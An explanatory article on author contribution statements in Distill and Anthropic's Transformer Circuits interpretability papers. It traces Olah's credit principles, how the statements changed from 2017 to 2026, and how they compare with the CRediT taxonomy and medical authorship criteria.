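# Author contribution statements in Distill and Anthropic's Transformer Circuits papers

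## Why say what each author did?

An author contribution statement is a passage in a research paper, usually near the end, in which the authors describe what each of them did. Such statements are routine in many sciences but less so in machine learning. Two connected publications in that field adopted them: Distill, an online journal that ran from 2016 to 2021, and the Transformer Circuits Thread, the website where the AI company Anthropic has published its interpretability research since 2021. The statements address a weakness of the ordinary author list, which gives only names in an order, so readers have to guess what each person did.

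### What an author list leaves out

Authors contribute different kinds of work to a paper, as well as different amounts. *Visible, Trackable, Forkable* (2026) points out that one person designs an experiment, another runs it, and someone else analyses the results or finds the funding, yet all of them are called "author". The author list reduces these differences to a single order. According to *Faculty appointments and the record of scholarship*, authors in the middle of the list run the greatest risk of losing credit, because readers assume they did less than the people at either end.

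Readers interpret the order of authors' names by convention, and conventions differ. The most common is decreasing order of contribution. Many natural sciences put the head of the laboratory last, while economics, mathematics and theoretical computer science usually list names alphabetically. *Every Author as First Author* (2023), a tongue-in-cheek proposal from MIT to print all the names on top of one another, describes these conventions. Machine learning mostly follows the natural sciences' convention. In the blog post *Carthusian Citation Credits*, machine learning researcher Bastian Rieck gives the rule of thumb that the first author is usually a doctoral student and the last is usually the principal investigator, the senior researcher who funds and supervises the work. Importance falls from the first name to the middle and then rises again. Papers do not explain this to outsiders, and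 even an insider cannot tell from the order whether a middle author did almost as much as the first or only suggested some references.

Researchers also disagree about what author order means. *Authorship ethics* (2021), a review of research on authorship, reports that authors in low- and middle-income countries regard first place as the most important, while those in rich countries regard last place as the most important. In one survey it covers, 32% of respondents would give first place to whoever most needed it for their career. The order of names on such a paper would not show how much work each author did.

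Author order is a poor way to credit engineers and designers. The first author is the person who led the study and the last is the person in charge, but neither position describes someone who kept a computing cluster running or drew the diagrams. Brown, Slaughter and Weber measured part of this problem for software in *Code Contribution and Credit in Science* (2025). They linked about 140,000 articles to their code repositories and trained a model to match authors with developer accounts. In the subset they analysed, 28.6% of articles had at least one code contributor who was not an author. The share of articles that left out a deserving author is probably lower, because repositories record trivial fixes along with major work and the matching model makes some errors.

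However, in the same data, first authors were more likely than other authors to have written code, so a good deal of programming does earn the best position on the list. People who specialise in coding seem to do worse. Brown and colleagues found that authors who more often contributed code had lower h-indices than colleagues who did not code, even after controlling for number of publications, usual author position and field. (A researcher has an h-index of *h* if *h* of their papers have at least *h* citations each.) This correlation cannot show that coding held anyone back. *Infrastructure Engineering* (2024) describes the lowest layer of research software, the general-purpose libraries it depends on, as often uncited and taken for granted.

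Some fields have rules that don't count a designer's work as authorship. *Authorship decision-making in the field of orthopedic surgery and sports medicine*, a survey of medical authors, followed authorship guidelines in listing illustration among the tasks that should not make someone an author. That may be reasonable for a drawing of a knee, but it makes little sense for an article whose main contribution is an interactive diagram, which is the kind Distill set out to publish.

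### Distill and the Transformer Circuits Thread

Distill was a peer-reviewed machine learning journal designed for the web. Its editors judged articles on the quality of their explanation as well as their science, and many articles had interactive diagrams. Giving researchers credit was part of the journal's purpose from the start. Distill's *Machine Learning Research Should Be Clear, Dynamic and Vivid* says that researchers who made something other than a conventional paper often got no credit until they wrote a "proxy paper" about it. Distill's guide for authors also presented the journal as neutral ground for joint work, since outside contributors may get less credit when an article appears on one person's website.

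By Distill's estimate, articles of this kind often took more than 100 hours to write and illustrate, and some of that work was done by people not listed as authors. Distill's editors (2021) wrote in their closing notice that volunteer editors had spent 50 hours or more improving some early submissions. Some authors responded by offering them co-authorship. An editor who accepted the offer would have had a stake in an article that the journal still had to accept or reject.

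Some of the research in Distill was on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what algorithms a neural network has learned by studying its weights (the numbers set by training) and its activations (the values it computes on a given input). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this to reconstructing readable source code from a finished program. Distill's Circuits thread had attempted this kind of analysis on models that process images. Chris Olah, who co-founded Distill and had led interpretability research at OpenAI, later co-founded Anthropic, where the team turned to language models.

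The paper by Elhage and colleagues opened the Transformer Circuits Thread in December 2021. Its list of 25 authors uses one symbol for core research contributors and another for core infrastructure contributors, and points to a contribution statement below. Nelson Elhage, the first author, has both symbols. Olah, the contact for correspondence, is listed last. The group behind the Thread was small for some years. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the team estimated that the whole field had perhaps 50 full-time posts and said it had 17 people itself. The Thread was still running in June 2026, when Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) included a short note with three named authors and a separate credit for its editor.

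### Olah's argument

Olah gave the fullest account in this circle of the reasons for contribution statements in *Collaboration & Credit Principles*, a post he published on his personal website on 30 May 2019. The practice had begun by 2017, when the Distill article "Feature Visualization" included a statement.

Olah begins with the need for trust in large collaborations, which he says produce much of the best work in machine learning. His examples are TensorFlow, Google's software library for machine learning, and AlphaGo, the program that beat leading human players at Go. Collaborations of 20 or more people depend on goodwill, which Olah treats as a shared resource that researchers can easily damage. He knew of several collaborations that had ended, and of people who had left teams or organisations, because of hurt feelings over attribution. Because trust matters, he argues, researchers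 should avoid appearing unfair as well as avoid cheating anyone, and should build goodwill where they can.

Disputes over credit tend to follow differences in power. Among these, Olah includes gender, race, seniority, distance from the rest of the team, and being an engineer or designer instead of a researcher. People with less power have the most reason to object and find it hardest to do so. Olah remarks that people are often ashamed to raise credit issues in case others find them unreasonable. An outsider cannot correct the record for them. Michael Nielsen, whose advice Olah acknowledges, had made a related point in *creative collaboration ideals and reality*, where he wrote that the audience at a jazz performance can mostly hear who is contributing what, whereas science is much less transparent and has no agreed norms for crediting individuals.

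Olah's main remedy is the contribution statement, and the first benefit he claims is nuance. An author order can only rank people, while a statement can record that one author had the idea, a second wrote the training code and a third designed the figures. Statements are better at conveying the kind of work than the amount, however. Rieck, who would like machine learning venues to encourage them, also finds that they have become a rote template. A sentence reporting that Alice conceived the project and Bob prepared the experiments doesn't show how hard either job was.

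Olah also claims, from personal experience, that statements make conversations about credit less contentious. A plausible reason is that people care about recognition for particular things they did, and a list has room for all of them. Reading the whole list may also remind each person of what the others contributed. Olah does not compare teams that used statements with teams that did not.

Olah is more tentative about honorary authors, people, usually senior, who are named on a paper without having contributed enough to it. He writes that a statement *may* reduce the problem by showing how involved they were. Surveys in medicine give this idea some support. According to the meta-analysis *Honorary authorship is highly prevalent in health sciences*, 26% of researchers thought a paper of theirs had an honorary co-author when the question mentioned no criteria. When researchers instead listed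 what their co-authors had done, and the surveyors compared the answers with the criteria of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, the figure was 51%. Describing tasks evidently reveals cases that a general question misses. But strict criteria may explain part of the gap, and the reviewers rated all 19 surveys as low in quality.

A more practical difficulty is that survey respondents can be candid about the head of their department, whereas that person normally sees a published statement before it appears. Rieck warns that outsiders cannot know whether every author agreed with the wording. The orthopaedic survey suggests this would matter most in groups that add a senior member to papers automatically. In those groups, the odds that a respondent perceived an honorary author were about three times as high, and the odds that a paper had one under the guidelines were about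 five times as high. Such a group could presumably also word a contribution statement to make its senior member's role sound legitimate.

### The recommended procedure

Most of the post is practical advice, and the order of the steps matters to it.

Work on credit begins while the project is still under way. One named person is responsible for checking with everyone who could plausibly be an author, or who might feel that they should be, even if the rest of the team disagrees. Olah wants a single person in charge because a duty shared by everybody is easily forgotten, and he wants nobody to settle authorship behind closed doors. In doubtful cases the team should include the person, because leaving out someone who deserves credit often does more harm than crediting someone who does not. That advice alone would encourage honorary authorship, but a contribution statement reduces the risk, since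 a long list of names misleads readers less when each person's work is described.

While the paper is in draft, the team writes "author order not finalized" under the names, uses a collective name, or leaves the names off. Otherwise, it may look as if whoever typed the first draft decided the order alone. The note also reminds everyone that they still need to discuss the order. The team keeps a running list of people to thank in the draft so that it doesn't forget them.

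Next the authors write a contribution statement that all of them accept, and only then do they discuss the order. Olah expects the statement to be the easier task, because it is more flexible and more objective. Once it exists, the discussion of order has an agreed starting point. *Ten simple rules for collaboratively writing a multi-authored paper* instead recommends that a team settle early in the project how much participation authorship requires, and suggests tracking tasks as a way to establish the order. The two approaches are compatible, and both use a record of work to help decide the order, but Olah's also uses it to make the order matter less.

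If people still disagree about order, Olah suggests finding out what each of them needs. One may care more about recognition inside the organisation, or from a particular person they respect, than about a place on the list. Another may need a certain position for practical reasons. Several main authors can share first place, randomise the order, or do both. If that fails, they bring in a neutral mediator, ideally their nearest shared manager or a respected researcher from outside. Olah insists on neutrality because a mediator who seems biased can make the dispute worse.

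The post ends its practical advice on authorship with a list of situations that need special care. Several directly concern engineers: getting contributions from people who will not be authors, losing a code history that showed who wrote what, and merging several projects into one larger paper without merging their author lists.

### Is credit zero-sum?

"Credit isn't zero sum," Olah writes in support of generosity, and he adds that sharing it gives people a reason to help next time. This is clearly true of descriptions of work, since saying who maintained the cluster doesn't detract from a description of who designed the experiment. It may also be true over a long series of projects, if generous researchers attract better collaborators.

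Other forms of credit are scarce. A citation in the text usually gives one surname followed by "et al.", and bibliographies mostly omit the asterisks that mark joint first authors. Rieck reports discussions about whether the first of two joint first authors has the better position, which suggests that people value it. He adds that some universities recognise only first and last authors. *And the credit goes to …*, a study of social scientists, observes that in fields that order names alphabetically, one more author may push the main author into the "et al." of future citations. Readers' attention and the jobs for which publications count are also limited.

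Olah's own procedure allows for some of this. It provides for shared first places, randomisation and mediation, which a team wouldn't need if credit were unlimited. In his more careful wording, listing all the work makes it *feel* as though there is more credit to go around. A contribution statement describes more of the work but doesn't change the number of first places. How much an engineer gains from it depends on whether people whose opinion matters to that engineer read the statement at the end of the paper.

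Olah called contribution statements standard practice in many academic fields and said that many journals, including Nature and PLoS (the Public Library of Science), required them. *Every Author as First Author*, however, describes Nature as encouraging them. Distill's guide for authors lists no such requirement, so the people who wrote its articles seem to have included the statements by choice.

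## What did the statements say, and how did they change?

### Tracing ideas in Distill

The statement at the end of *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, Distill, November 2017) traces how individual ideas passed from one person to another. The article is about making pictures of what a neuron in an image-recognition network responds to. A program starts with random noise and changes the image step by step so that the chosen neuron responds more strongly. The statement has three headings: writing, exposition and diagrams; research; and infrastructure.

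Under research, the statement describes preconditioning as probably the article's biggest technical contribution. Without some correction, the program produces images full of fine-grained noise, which excite the neuron but look like nothing in particular. Preconditioning produces much better images by changing the coordinates in which the program takes its steps, so that coarse and fine patterns carry equal weight and colours vary independently. Alex Mordvintsev had discovered in earlier work that evening out the frequencies in the gradient (the signal that tells the program how to change each pixel) made a radical difference. Chris Olah reinterpreted this as gradient descent in a different basis, and the two then tried several ways of representing images. Mordvintsev also introduced a term that pushes several pictures of one neuron to differ from each other, and Olah refined its use.

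The citation lists Olah first, Mordvintsev second and Schubert last. According to the statement, all the experiments build on code that Mordvintsev wrote, and Schubert made several of the diagrams, refined the others and created an appendix with pictures for the whole network. A reader who went only by the author order and applied the natural-science convention would take Schubert for the supervisor and might assume that Mordvintsev did the least. Readers can check part of the statement against the article's own history of the field, which lists Mordvintsev's 2016 work on normalising gradient frequencies, but they can't check who thought of reinterpreting that work. The statement also doesn't indicate how long anything took.

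This kind of tracing is harder when one project produces several papers. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) worked out how an image-recognition network detects curves, then built a network by hand that does the same job. The article was part of Distill's Circuits thread, and they begin its contribution statement by saying that the work is hard to divide between the thread's papers. The team had done much of the research on curve neurons before deciding to publish separately on what the neurons do and how the network builds them. They therefore tried to list only what each person contributed to explaining how the network builds them.

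Some contributions to the article could not be separated from work on the wider project. The statement credits Gabriel Goh, the second of six authors, with helping to discover many of the techniques for studying circuits closely, and with suggestions throughout. Those techniques served the whole project, so Goh's place in the author list may reflect more than work on this article. But the article depended on the techniques, so leaving them out of the statement would have been worse.

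Design is more prominent in this statement than in the 2017 one. "Interface Design & Prototyping" is the first of four headings, ahead of conceptual contributions, writing and infrastructure. Olah prototyped many of the diagrams, Nick Cammarata extended them, and Shan Carter helped design a figure that shows how earlier families of neurons lead up to the curve detectors. *Feature Visualization* thanks Carter for design feedback in its acknowledgments rather than its contribution statement.

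Distill did not require any of this, but its editors promised to consider the practice of journals they respected when their own policies did not cover an ethical question. They gave PLOS as an example, which according to Olah required contribution statements. Olah and Schubert co-wrote both articles, so the two statements are weak evidence of what other Distill authors did.

### Twenty-five authors

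"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits", by Elhage and colleagues, has a much longer author list. It analyses very small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, and describes how attention heads, the components that move information from one word to another, work together. Its contribution statement has eight headings: theoretical framework, analysis of toy models, writing, infrastructure for analysing models, visualizations, model training, cluster, and other contributions.

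The 25 names are listed in groups, with alphabetical order within each group. The three people with the core research mark come first (Elhage, Nanda and Olsson), followed by the three others with the core infrastructure mark (Henighan, Joseph and Mann). Next are 13 people with no mark, then five more, including Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and finally Olah. Nova DasSarma's eleventh place therefore reflects the alphabet as much as DasSarma's contribution. Nelson Elhage's first place, which is why others cite the paper as "Elhage et al.", could also be alphabetical.

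The statement gives far more information about DasSarma, who managed the research cluster with Tom Henighan, kept it stable, and helped with the unusual jobs that interpretability experiments needed to run on it. Henighan has the infrastructure mark, but DasSarma does not. This may be because Henighan was also a core contributor to model training, but the authors don't say how much work a mark required.

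Elhage appears under six of the eight headings, a range of work that two symbols next to his name could not convey. With help from Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish and Olah, he built Garcon, a software library that gives researchers access to the activations and parameters of models of any size. The paper describes it as the crucial piece of infrastructure for its analysis. Elhage also trained or otherwise created the small models in the paper, found evidence that some neurons clear out information that other parts of the network have stored, and edited the draft.

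Some of the software also received credit outside the statement. The Thread's feed, as relayed by RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, has separate December 2021 entries for Garcon and for PySvelte, Olah's library for interactive diagrams. Other researchers could therefore cite or link to the tools directly.

Although Olah is listed last, he contributed directly to the research as well as leading the project. He developed the basic ideas of the framework, discovered induction heads (attention heads that look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it), analysed the small models with Neel Nanda, and drafted the article. In the statement, the authors describe the work of Elhage, Olsson, Nanda and Olah and call all four "these core research contributors". In the author list, however, only the first three have the symbol for core research contributors, and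 Olah has only the one for correspondence.

The authors also credit work that does not appear in the paper. Elhage and Catherine Olsson built an internal website where colleagues could edit text and watch the model's activations change. The authors write that it was very important to their thinking. They also credit the people who built Anthropic's system for training large models because, although the models in the paper are tiny, experiments on large ones informed the framework.

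That reasoning is fair, but it is hard to know how far to extend it. According to the statement, most of Anthropic's technical staff had contributed to the training system, so the same reasoning could have justified listing them as authors on every interpretability paper the company published. The statement names at least 20 of the 25 authors and credits larger groups collectively, including "all staff at Anthropic" for feedback.

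The boundary of authorship was uncertain for people who gave feedback. Deep Ganguli, Liane Lovitt and Tom Conerly are listed as authors, and the statement credits them with testing ways of explaining the ideas and commenting on them. Martin Wattenberg and four other correspondents appear only in the acknowledgments, although they also gave detailed comments, which the authors say exceeded anything they could reasonably have hoped for. Lovitt appears in both the author list and the acknowledgments. Being part of the company that did the research seems to have mattered as well as the type of contribution, which a reader could not have noticed without the statement.

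### Work that could not be separated

The theoretical framework came out of about a year of conversations and experiments among Elhage, Olsson, Nanda and Olah. Elhage and colleagues write that it is impossible to disentangle everything that went into it, so they give examples of what each of the four did and warn that these are only a small part.

*Curve Circuits* took a different approach and tried to subtract the work that belonged to other papers. Giving examples is more realistic for ideas that developed in conversation, but the choice of examples affects how readers see each person. Olsson "carefully characterized dozens of neurons and attention heads", which is easy to picture, while Nanda "greatly improved our thinking on how attention heads compose", which could mean one decisive remark or months of work. The vaguer description is not evidence that Nanda did less.

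The statement was written to share credit and is not a complete record of who wrote which code, so it is also of limited use for finding out who was responsible for a mistake. The team later reported a bug in its library for handling large matrices. The code computed the wrong quantity when measuring how strongly attention heads feed into one another. One diagram was wrong as a result, and the heads in one of the models interacted more than the team had thought. The correction refers to "the implementer" without a name, and the contribution statement does not describe the library.

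### From two marks to one

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) lists 27 authors and marks eight of them as core contributors. It has no separate mark for infrastructure, which Anthropic's team dropped sometime between December 2021 and March 2025.

The authors do not explain the change, but the research suggests a reason. Their method replaces part of a language model with a substitute whose units are easier to interpret, then maps how those units influence one another as the model responds to a prompt. Much of this work is engineering. For a model with n layers, training the substitute takes n times the network bandwidth of training a simpler version. The authors also count the interactive interface for exploring the maps among their key methodological decisions. Dividing such a team into researchers and infrastructure engineers would be somewhat arbitrary, and Elhage had already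 received both marks in 2021.

A single mark puts engineers on the same level as researchers, which fits Olah's concern about differences in power. But readers can no longer tell from the author list that some of the central work was infrastructure. To learn that, they have to read the contribution statement, which has six headings: infrastructure and tools, the interactive interface, the method, the case studies, work on the paper itself, and leadership.

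Model training and the cluster no longer have their own headings. Ameisen and colleagues thank the company's Pretraining and Finetuning teams for training the two models they studied, and the Systems team for supporting the cluster. They also thank the security, IT, facilities, recruiting and people operations teams. The only person they name in this passage is Stuart Ritchie, of the communications team. Someone who did the same work for this paper that DasSarma did in 2021 might therefore be credited only as an unnamed member of the Systems team.

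This matters more to people who run clusters and train models than the loss of a symbol. It probably reflects the company's growth. In 2021, the interpretability researchers worked closely with the people building Anthropic's first training systems. By 2025, they were one team among many, studying models that other teams had made. A list of everyone who contributed to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the two models, would have been very long, but thanking a team doesn't help readers identify its members.

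### The papers of 2026

Full statements continued into 2026. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, July 2026), which has 16 authors, presented the Jacobian lens, a technique for working out from a model's internal activity which words it is disposed to produce. A lecture slide in *【DL輪読会】Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Liang, 2026) reproduces the paper's author line, which marks Wes Gurnee, Nicholas Sofroniew and Jack Lindsey as core contributors.

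The statement begins with the origin of the project and, like the one from 2017, credits ideas to individuals. Gurnee and Lindsey conceived the technique, and Mateusz Piotrowski and Gurnee wrote the first implementation. Lindsey and Sofroniew proposed experiments to connect the results with global workspace theory, an account from neuroscience of how information becomes available to conscious thought. The statement then lists credit for the experiments under nine headings, such as alignment auditing and post-training effects. Elhage and colleagues had mostly sorted credit by type of work. Sorting it by experiment makes it easier for readers to find whom to ask about a particular result.

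Infrastructure contributors are still named under their own heading, "Supporting infrastructure", which arguably suggests a lower standing than "core infrastructure contributor" did in 2021. Piotrowski built the software that made the technique efficient to run and prepared the code for public release. Adam Pearce and Gurnee built the interactive visualizations, and Ben Thompson and David Abrahams trained additional tools used in several experiments. Of these five people, only Gurnee has the core mark, so a reader would learn very little about the others from the author line alone.

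The 2026 paper also treats leadership differently. *Circuit Tracing* listed Olah and Kelley Rivoire as authors, but Gurnee and colleagues thank them for organisational leadership without listing them as authors. They also thank Conerly, who was an author in 2021 with credit for feedback on the explanations, for helping to review the paper. Lindsey, the last author, supervised the project but also ran some of the early experiments and helped lead the drafting. These choices fit Olah's hope that statements might discourage honorary authorship. But one paper does not establish a policy, and Olah, Rivoire and Conerly may have been less involved than before.

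Smaller papers can be less explicit. The header of *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) has a correspondence mark but no core mark, and it does not direct readers to a contribution statement. With three authors there is less to explain, although *Feature Visualization* also had three and included a full statement. The Thread's short updates, which Anthropic asks readers to treat like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, are more informal still and use bylines instead of contribution statements.

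| Paper | Year | Authors | Contributor marks | Headings in the statement |
|---|---|---:|---|---|
| *Feature Visualization* | 2017 | 3 | None | 3 |
| *Curve Circuits* | 2021 | 6 | None | 4 |
| Elhage and colleagues | 2021 | 25 | Core research (3 people); core infrastructure (4, including Elhage, who has both) | 8 |
| Ameisen and colleagues | 2025 | 27 | Core contributor (8) | 6 |
| Gurnee and colleagues | 2026 | 16 | Core contributor (3) | 4, plus 9 for individual experiments and topics |
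| Turner and colleagues | 2026 | 3 | None | No statement announced in the header |

Anthropic's interpretability work outside the Thread does not always include an author contribution statement. The table of contents of *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published on the company's Alignment Science Blog in November, lists a section for acknowledgements but none for author contributions. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the company Goodfire published the same month, has a contributions section. Its co-authors include Nick Cammarata, who was first author on *Curve Circuits*.

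## How do they compare with the CRediT taxonomy?

Researchers writing for Distill and the Transformer Circuits Thread chose their own headings and wrote as much as they liked under each. Many scientific journals instead have authors pick roles from a fixed list, the Contributor Roles Taxonomy (CRediT). CRediT makes contributions easier to count and compare, but it leaves out much of what makes the Distill and Anthropic statements informative.

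### Fourteen roles

Journals introduced contribution statements in the late 1990s and used their own categories for more than a decade, as Larivière, Pontille and Sugimoto recount in *Investigating the division of scientific labor using the Contributor Roles Taxonomy (CRediT)* (2021). A partnership between medical journals and standards organisations produced CRediT in 2015. The National Information Standards Organization (NISO, 2022) later made it a formal standard, which the American National Standards Institute approved in January 2022.

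Eight of CRediT's 14 roles cover research tasks: conceptualization, methodology, software, data curation, investigation, formal analysis, validation and visualization. Two cover writing, one for the original draft and one for review and editing. The other four are funding acquisition, project administration, supervision and resources, which means providing things such as samples, instruments or computing. One person can have several roles, and several people can share one. *Making contributions visible*, a 2026 proposal for extending CRediT, explains that authors can also mark each contribution as lead, equal or supporting.

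Allen, Kiermer and colleagues (2025), in *The Contributor Role Taxonomy (CRediT) at ten*, searched a large publications database and found CRediT roles in more than 3.2 million articles, preprints and conference papers from 2015 to 2024. In 2024, 22.5% of publications with searchable full text included them. In an open review of the study, a group of readers warned that full text may be easier to get from some publishers and countries than from others. They also objected that recorded roles may not be meaningful, since authors may fill in the form only because the publisher requires it.

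Publishers also differ in how they record CRediT roles. In *Enhancing, Understanding and Adoption of the Contributor Roles Taxonomy (CRediT)*, Hosseini, Kerridge and colleagues (2026), who are members of the committee that manages the taxonomy, report that PLOS requires CRediT in all its journals and has built it into its submission system, while many other publishers collect it only as a passage at the end of the manuscript. Such a passage uses the standard terms, but the roles don't reach the databases where they could be counted. Crossref, which distributes publishers' article records, announced in July 2024 that it planned to include CRediT roles.

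### Who may be an author

CRediT describes work and does not decide who deserves to be an author. Medical journals have separate rules for that. ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, sets four conditions, and an author must meet all of them:

- making a substantial contribution to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting its data;
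- drafting the work or reviewing it critically for important intellectual content;
- approving the final version;
- agreeing to be accountable for all aspects of the work.

Anyone who doesn't meet all four conditions belongs in the acknowledgments. The committee encourages journals to publish contribution statements, but notes that they don't settle how much work, or what quality of work, makes someone an author. Someone who only kept a computing cluster running would probably fail the first condition. Anthropic's researchers can still list that person as an author because they publish on their own website.

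The CRediT roles can be combined with the ICMJE authorship criteria to look for doubtful authors. In *Beyond Authorship*, Maddi and Teixeira da Silva (2024) sorted the CRediT roles by whether each would be enough for authorship on its own, and ruled out funding acquisition, project administration, supervision and resources. They then checked 81,823 papers that PLOS ONE published between January 2018 and June 2023, and found that 9.14% had at least one author whose declared roles did not qualify. This affected more than 14,000 people. The true figure could well be higher, because they assumed that every author had met the last two ICMJE conditions, and because an honorary author who claimed to have reviewed the draft would also have passed.

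### "Zoom In" in CRediT terms

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) introduced Distill's Circuits thread and argued that the connections between a network's neurons contain algorithms people can understand. It has six authors, and its contribution statement gives the history of the research.

In 2018, Chris Olah began trying to explain neurons through their weights and developed several tools to do so. Gabriel Goh extended this work and discovered the first motif (a pattern that recurs across circuits), which was the use of negative weights for specialization. Nick Cammarata then took up the research, worked out much larger and deeper circuits, and introduced the connection to systems biology. Ludwig Schubert analysed one family of neurons in detail. Michael Petrov, Shan Carter, Schubert and Cammarata built infrastructure. Olah wrote most of the text and gave advice throughout, and Cammarata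 helped with the framing and revised the final version.

In CRediT terms, the statement comes out roughly as follows, with the authors in their published order:

| CRediT role | Olah | Cammarata | Schubert | Goh | Petrov | Carter |
|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| Conceptualization | ✓ | ✓ | | | | |
| Methodology | ✓ | | | | | |
| Software | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ |
| Investigation | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | |
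| Supervision | ✓ | | | | | |
| Writing – original draft | ✓ (lead) | | | | | |
| Writing – review & editing | | ✓ | | | | |
| Visualization | | | | | | |
| Data curation, formal analysis, validation | | | | | | |
| Funding acquisition, project administration, resources | | | | | | |

The CRediT table obscures Goh's contribution the most. It reduces his discovery to a tick for investigation, which NISO's *CRediT, Contributor Roles Taxonomy* (2022) defines as performing experiments or collecting data and evidence. Schubert has the same tick for studying one family of neurons. Counting ticks would rank Goh level with Petrov and Carter and well below Cammarata, although Cammarata took up research that Goh had already extended. The table can't show that sequence, and the author order, which lists Goh fourth, hides it too.

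Some of the ticks are also debatable. Finding a motif might count as formal analysis, or as conceptualization if "ideas" includes ideas about results. Two people could reasonably code this statement differently, so comparisons between papers are less exact than the shared vocabulary makes them look.

For Petrov and Carter, however, CRediT loses almost no detail. The original statement says only that they helped build "a variety of infrastructural tools", which is hardly more informative than a tick next to CRediT's "Software" role.

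The empty rows can also show where a statement left work out. "Zoom In" relies heavily on diagrams, yet its statement doesn't say who made them. CRediT's 14 roles include visualization, so authors working through the list would have had to think about it. Some researchers surveyed for *Considering Contribution Statements in Visualization and HCI Research* (Solen, Willett and McNutt, 2026) valued CRediT because it reminded them of work their colleagues had done.

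Fixed terms also make large studies practical. Larivière and colleagues used CRediT to study how teams divided their work on 30,054 papers in PLOS journals. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (2026) covers 117,211 papers from a single journal, before and after the release of ChatGPT. Its main analyses merge the 14 roles into six broader groups, which loses some of the distinctions CRediT makes. A similar study of Distill's statements would require someone to read and code each one first, with the same doubts that arise over Goh.

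### Clusters, trained models and diagrams

CRediT has no separate role for infrastructure, but cluster upkeep fits two of its roles, based on the example tasks that Hosseini and colleagues give for each. Software includes maintaining and optimising digital infrastructure, and resources includes maintaining equipment and coordinating computational resources. Nova DasSarma, who helped manage Anthropic's research cluster in 2021, could have claimed either role or both.

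Choosing between the Software and Resources roles matters if anyone uses them to judge authorship. Under Maddi and Teixeira da Silva's scheme, the Software role is enough to make someone an author, but the Resources role is not. The same work could therefore make someone a legitimate author or an improper one, depending on which role they selected.

Model training is harder to place. Methodology includes the "creation of models", which may or may not be meant to cover training a neural network. Software would suit someone who wrote the training code. Resources might be the best choice when one team trains a model and another studies it, as happened with Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* in 2025. A reader who saw any of these roles listed would not guess that it meant model training.

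Interactive diagrams fit CRediT better, because the examples for the visualization role include interactive media for communicating findings, and the programming behind a diagram can count as software. But CRediT has no role for design, and Solen and colleagues found that many of their participants had to report design work as software or resources. Participants also found the visualization role confusing in a field where visualizations are the object of research, and some suggested renaming it "paper figures". *Feature Visualization* would have had the same problem in 2017, because its pictures were both the research results and the illustrations.

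Solen and colleagues surveyed only 21 people, recruited through McNutt's recent collaborators and their contacts, so the survey cannot show how common these complaints are. It does compare the two forms directly, because each participant described a recent paper in their own words before trying CRediT. Willett, who took part in the survey before becoming a co-author, said that CRediT "just smacks of a bunch of assumptions" from the physical sciences.

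### How informative and accurate are statements?

In a 2017 study, Henry Sauermann and Carolin Haeussler compared author order with contribution statements in more than 12,000 articles and surveyed over 6,000 corresponding authors. They found that author order often did not match the contribution statements, according to Georgia Tech's *Contribution statements and author order on research studies still leave readers guessing*. University of Passau's *Whose name comes first?* adds that the risk of misjudging someone's contribution from the author order grew with team size. This supports the case for contribution statements in papers with author lists as long as Anthropic's.

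However, only a minority of respondents found statements more useful than author order. Researchers used statements to learn what skills each person brought, and author order to judge who did how much. The statements contained little about effort or how important a contribution was to the project. Author order seems to convey some of that information, though crudely.

Distill's form of statement can show which contributions were most important. The one in *Feature Visualization*, for example, identifies what was probably the biggest technical contribution, which a list of tasks would not do. But the Distill and Anthropic statements record effort no better than CRediT does.

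Contribution statements are hard to verify because outsiders rarely have an independent record of the work. *Writing Patterns Reveal a Hidden Division of Labor in Scientific Teams* (2025) describes a partial test, which inferred who wrote a paper from the macros (shorthand commands) in its source files for LaTeX, a typesetting system common in technical fields. The researchers compared the results with about 1,275 contribution statements from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and *PLOS ONE*. When the method identified someone as a writer, the statement agreed 88% of the time, but the method found only 69% of the people the statements listed as writers.

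The researchers used the statements to test their method, but the high agreement is also weak evidence that the statements are accurate. It's less clear why the method missed some of the credited writers. Some may have claimed too much, while others may have commented on a draft or written passages without leaving recognisable macros. The comparison covers only writing, so it can't show whether people describe their experiments or engineering accurately.

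CRediT also fits some kinds of paper better than others. In *How do data authors perform in data-intensive research activities?*, Yang, Yu and Liu (2025) studied data papers, which describe a dataset. They concluded that the taxonomy could not fully capture the work behind these papers and proposed a separate version for them. In their data, authors who did software and similar tasks tended to rank higher in the author order, so engineers in that field may depend less on a contribution statement for recognition.

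### Ticking boxes or writing prose

The main complaint about CRediT in *At the credit crossroads*, an essay in The Transmitter on authorship in neuroscience, is that the fixed roles misdescribe varied and changing work. Hosseini and colleagues accept that the roles, unchanged since 2015, need updating. But they argue that the many proposed additions reflect the needs of different disciplines, that no single list could satisfy everyone, and that a much longer list would be harder to use across fields. They also say a revision would take coordination and money that are not currently available.

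The Transmitter also objects that journals apply CRediT only to authors, which leaves out technical staff who don't qualify for authorship. This is a fault in how journals use the taxonomy, since CRediT is meant for "authors and other contributors", according to Hosseini and colleagues. A journal could therefore record the roles of people in the acknowledgments too.

A more basic weakness is that CRediT's roles are vague. The lead, equal and supporting labels help when authors use them, but in 2017 only one of the ten prominent journals that Sauermann and Haeussler examined required authors to specify levels of contribution. Even with these labels, readers could not have learned what Goh found from "investigation, lead".

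Prose contribution statements take up space, which is a problem at conferences with page limits, and Solen and colleagues recommend exempting the statements from those limits. Length matters less on a website like Distill's. CRediT is not always quicker to complete than prose, as some of Solen's participants said that using it properly took considerable time and effort.

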